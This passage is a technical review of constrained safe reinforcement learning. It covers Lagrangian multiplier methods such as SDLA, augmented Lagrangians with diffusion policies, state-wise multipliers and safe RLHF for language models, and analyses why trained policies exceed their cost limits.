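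Yang and colleagues' method, tested with six seeds on four speed-limit tasks, kept its average cost within the limit on all four. A trust-region method with a learned multiplier exceeded the limit on three tasks, as did IPO, an older log-barrier method, so a barrier alone doesn't ensure that a policy meets its limit. EPO, which uses adaptive penalties, met all four limits but earned less reward. The limits were loose, between 250 and 465, because Yang and colleagues set them at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. Their claim that their method always has a lower cumulative violation than Lagrangian methods can't be true in general, since a Lagrangian run that starts with a high multiplier may never violate the limit.

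The method in *Structural Dual Adaptation*, called SDLA, discards the running total of violations. After each batch of episodes it solves a small problem for the multiplier. Unless the solution hits its lower or upper bound, it satisfies

$$\lambda=\beta\,(c+m-d),$$

where *c* is the batch's average cost and *m* is an average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. If all episodes cost the same, *m* equals *c* and the penalty starts at half the limit. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 when every episode costs 20 and 2.5 when every episode costs 25.

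On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees through a camera, SDLA was the only method whose average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. PPO with PID control exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than 5%, and training with a slightly stricter limit might have brought all nine within it. Starting early does not fully explain SDLA's results. On Ant, a variant with a fixed starting point at half the limit exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for SDLA. The comparison does not include PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter limit, which would be the natural baseline.

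SDLA keeps no running total, so nothing forces its cost towards the limit if β is wrong. The convergence theorem covers small problems without neural networks. It guarantees the best constrained policy only if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by *m* at the optimum, and that multiplier is unknown until the problem is solved.

### Why trained policies exceed their limits

Violations in these experiments can have several causes, and a final average cost does not show which ones are present. Each cause breaks a different assumption of the theorems and has its own test.

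| Cause | Assumption that fails | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The cost critic predicts too little cost | The algorithm knows each policy's costs almost exactly | Run the policy from the same states and compare measured costs with predictions |
| The policy class is too narrow | The network can come close to any policy | Train a more flexible policy with the same critics and limit |
| Training and testing measure different costs | The limit applies to the reported cost | Calculate the discounted and plain totals from the same episodes |
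| Costly events are rare | Each batch gives an accurate cost estimate | Test on enough episodes to bound the rate of those events |
| The multiplier reacts late | The policy adapts almost fully to each multiplier value | Record cost and multiplier at every update and count the updates until the cost is back within the limit |

The first cause is error in the critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. The policy favors actions with low predicted costs, so the critic's errors do not average out. Suppose five actions each cost 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lowest estimate is 8 unless all five are too high, so its average is 8.125. Critics also learn from their own predictions for the next step, which carries the error back to earlier steps. If every step lowers the estimate by 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99,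 the prediction ends up 10 too low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas an underestimate of cost can make a policy unsafe.

The problem is worse for off-policy methods, which reuse episodes from earlier policies so that they need less new data. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, severely underestimated costs and satisfied constraints poorly. Its proposed method trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound on the true cost instead of a single estimate. This helps when the critics disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost for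 returning to similar ones. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also attribute violations to exploration, because an agent that tries actions for their possible reward, without regard to cost, violates constraints while collecting data. They bound the cost of exploration directly.

The harm from a biased critic depends on how the multiplier is updated. PPO-Lagrangian updates it from measured costs, so the critic's bias affects only the policy update. Some off-policy methods also use the critic to update the multiplier. There, if the critic underestimates the cost by 10 and the limit is 25, the multiplier stops rising when the true cost falls to 35.

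Discounting can cause a larger mismatch than any critic. If an episode has 1,000 steps and a total cost of 25, spread evenly, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 is only 2.5. A limit of 25 on discounted cost would therefore allow an undiscounted total of about 250. Formal descriptions of these methods nearly always limit discounted cost, while benchmark tables report undiscounted totals. SDLA's formulas, for example, use discounted costs, but its final costs of around 20 make sense only if the code compares undiscounted totals with the limit. Even when the multiplier uses undiscounted totals, the cost critic is usually discounted, as in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, so the policy update still gives little weight to harm late in an episode.

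Even an unbiased estimate of expected cost is unreliable when costs are rare. Suppose an accident costs 1,000 and happens in one episode in 100, so it adds 10 to the expected cost. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and there is an 82% chance that none of them has an accident. The measured cost is then 10 too low, which can cause the multiplier to fall. In the remaining batches, it is at least 40 too high, and the multiplier jumps. After training, 20 test episodes without an accident are weak evidence of a low accident rate, since it takes about 300 to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

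*SGPC* (2026) argues that stopping the oscillation that comes with late multipliers requires pushing the policy towards safety even after it has become safe. The best evidence that lag matters comes from SDLA's logs. On Ant, the multiplier changed by an average of 0.0075 per update in PPO-Lagrangian and 0.0865 in SDLA. The cost exceeded the limit by an average of 3.25 in PPO-Lagrangian and 0.18 in SDLA, counting safe updates as zero. But the two methods also aim at different costs, so the speed of the multiplier cannot explain all of the difference. *CSPO* proposes two measures that would help here: how long a policy takes to return to safety after a violation, and how often it violates its limit over the whole of training.

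### A more flexible policy

Most neural-network policies for robots draw each action from a bell curve around a single preferred action, so they cannot represent an even choice between swerving left and swerving right. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and refines it in five steps, each following a learned direction towards actions with a better Lagrangian value. Different starting actions can lead to different final actions, so the policy can represent both swerves.

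A plain Lagrangian made this policy unstable. Early in training, the critics' gradients are noisy and the multiplier fluctuates, so the directions that guide the refinement keep changing. Cheng and colleagues therefore minimise an augmented Lagrangian for each state and action,

$$L_A(s,a)=-Q_r(s,a)+\frac{\big[\lambda+\rho\,(Q_c(s,a)-d)\big]_+^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho},$$

where *Q<sub>r</sub>* and *Q<sub>c</sub>* are the predicted future reward and cost after taking action *a* in state *s*. The effective price of cost is λ + ρ(*Q<sub>c</sub>* − *d*), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, it is 4 for an action whose predicted cost is 3 above the limit, and zero for one whose predicted cost is 2 below. The price now reacts to each action's own predicted cost without waiting for λ to change.

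The method met the cost limit on all the navigation and speed-limit tasks in tests with ten seeds. The off-policy Lagrangian baselines had the same number of cost critics, so better cost estimates alone do not explain the result. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to SAC, which keeps the Gaussian policy, brought no consistent improvement, and the diffusion policy was unstable with a plain Lagrangian. The method therefore seems to need both the diffusion policy and the augmented Lagrangian.

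The theoretical support is weaker. Cheng and colleagues state that the augmented term leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the optimal multiplier. In classical optimisation this works because the term vanishes when the constraint holds exactly. Here the term applies to each action's cost, which can be above or below the limit even when the average cost equals it, so the term may not vanish.

In a single step of the machine with a cost limit of 0.25, an entropy weight of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.91, the ordinary Lagrangian makes the machine go fast with probability 1/4, as it should. With ρ = 1, the augmented version adds a penalty of 0.28 to going fast and 0.03 to going slow, which reduces the probability of going fast to below 3%. Lowering the multiplier to 0.66 restores it to 1/4, so training can correct the error in this case. With more than two actions, there may be no multiplier that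 corrects it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the complete algorithm, and they ran all their tests in simulation.

### Multipliers that depend on the state

A single learned multiplier responds to the average over starting states, so it has no reason to rise when a low cost from one state offsets a high cost from another. To enforce the limit from every starting state, each state needs its own multiplier. The Lagrangian becomes

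$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[V_r(s)-\lambda(s)\,(V_c(s)-d)\big],$$

where *V<sub>r</sub>*(*s*) and *V<sub>c</sub>*(*s*) are the expected reward and cost from state *s*. With too many states for a table, a multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs λ(*s*). Training raises its output where *V<sub>c</sub>*(*s*) exceeds the limit and lowers it elsewhere.

The stricter, state-wise limit relies more heavily on the critic. An algorithm can measure the average cost of a batch directly, but a robot may never visit exactly the same state twice, so the critic has to predict *V<sub>c</sub>*(*s*). The multiplier network also tends to give neighbouring states similar multipliers, so a few dangerous states among many safe ones may get a multiplier that is too low. If no policy can meet the limit from some state, the multiplier there rises indefinitely. This can be a useful warning, but it makes training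 unstable unless the designer caps the multiplier or removes such states from the constraint. To test a state-wise limit, we would have to run many episodes from each of a range of starting states, compute the average cost for each state, and check the highest of these averages rather than the overall average.

Cheng and colleagues' method is in between. It learns one multiplier, but the effective weight on cost varies with the state and action. However, it compares the predicted future cost with the full limit in every state, regardless of how much cost the agent has already incurred. An agent that has incurred 20 of its 25 allowed units of cost can still choose an action with a predicted future cost of 20 without the extra penalty.

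### Language models

In constrained fine-tuning of a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the episode. Safe RLHF, the earlier method that trains separate scorers for helpfulness and harm, limits the average harm score over prompts. Suppose negative scores mean harmless and the average may not exceed zero. If 990 answers score −1 and ten score 50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit because the many mildly harmless answers offset the ten very harmful ones.

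Rectified policy optimization removes this cancellation by replacing negative scores with zero before averaging. The average in the example is then 0.5, so the model exceeds the limit. The multiplier now responds only to violations, but the usual bounds on it do not apply, as with other limits of zero. The method also depends on the accuracy of the harm scorer, because a harmful answer that the scorer rates as harmless counts as zero.

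The proofs for these methods average over training as well. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the reward shortfall averaged over all *T* iterations. Part of the bound shrinks as 1/√*T*, but more iterations do not reduce the rest, which comes from limited samples and from cutting episodes short. A developer who releases the final model would need to test it separately, with enough dangerous prompts to find out how often it answers them harmfully.
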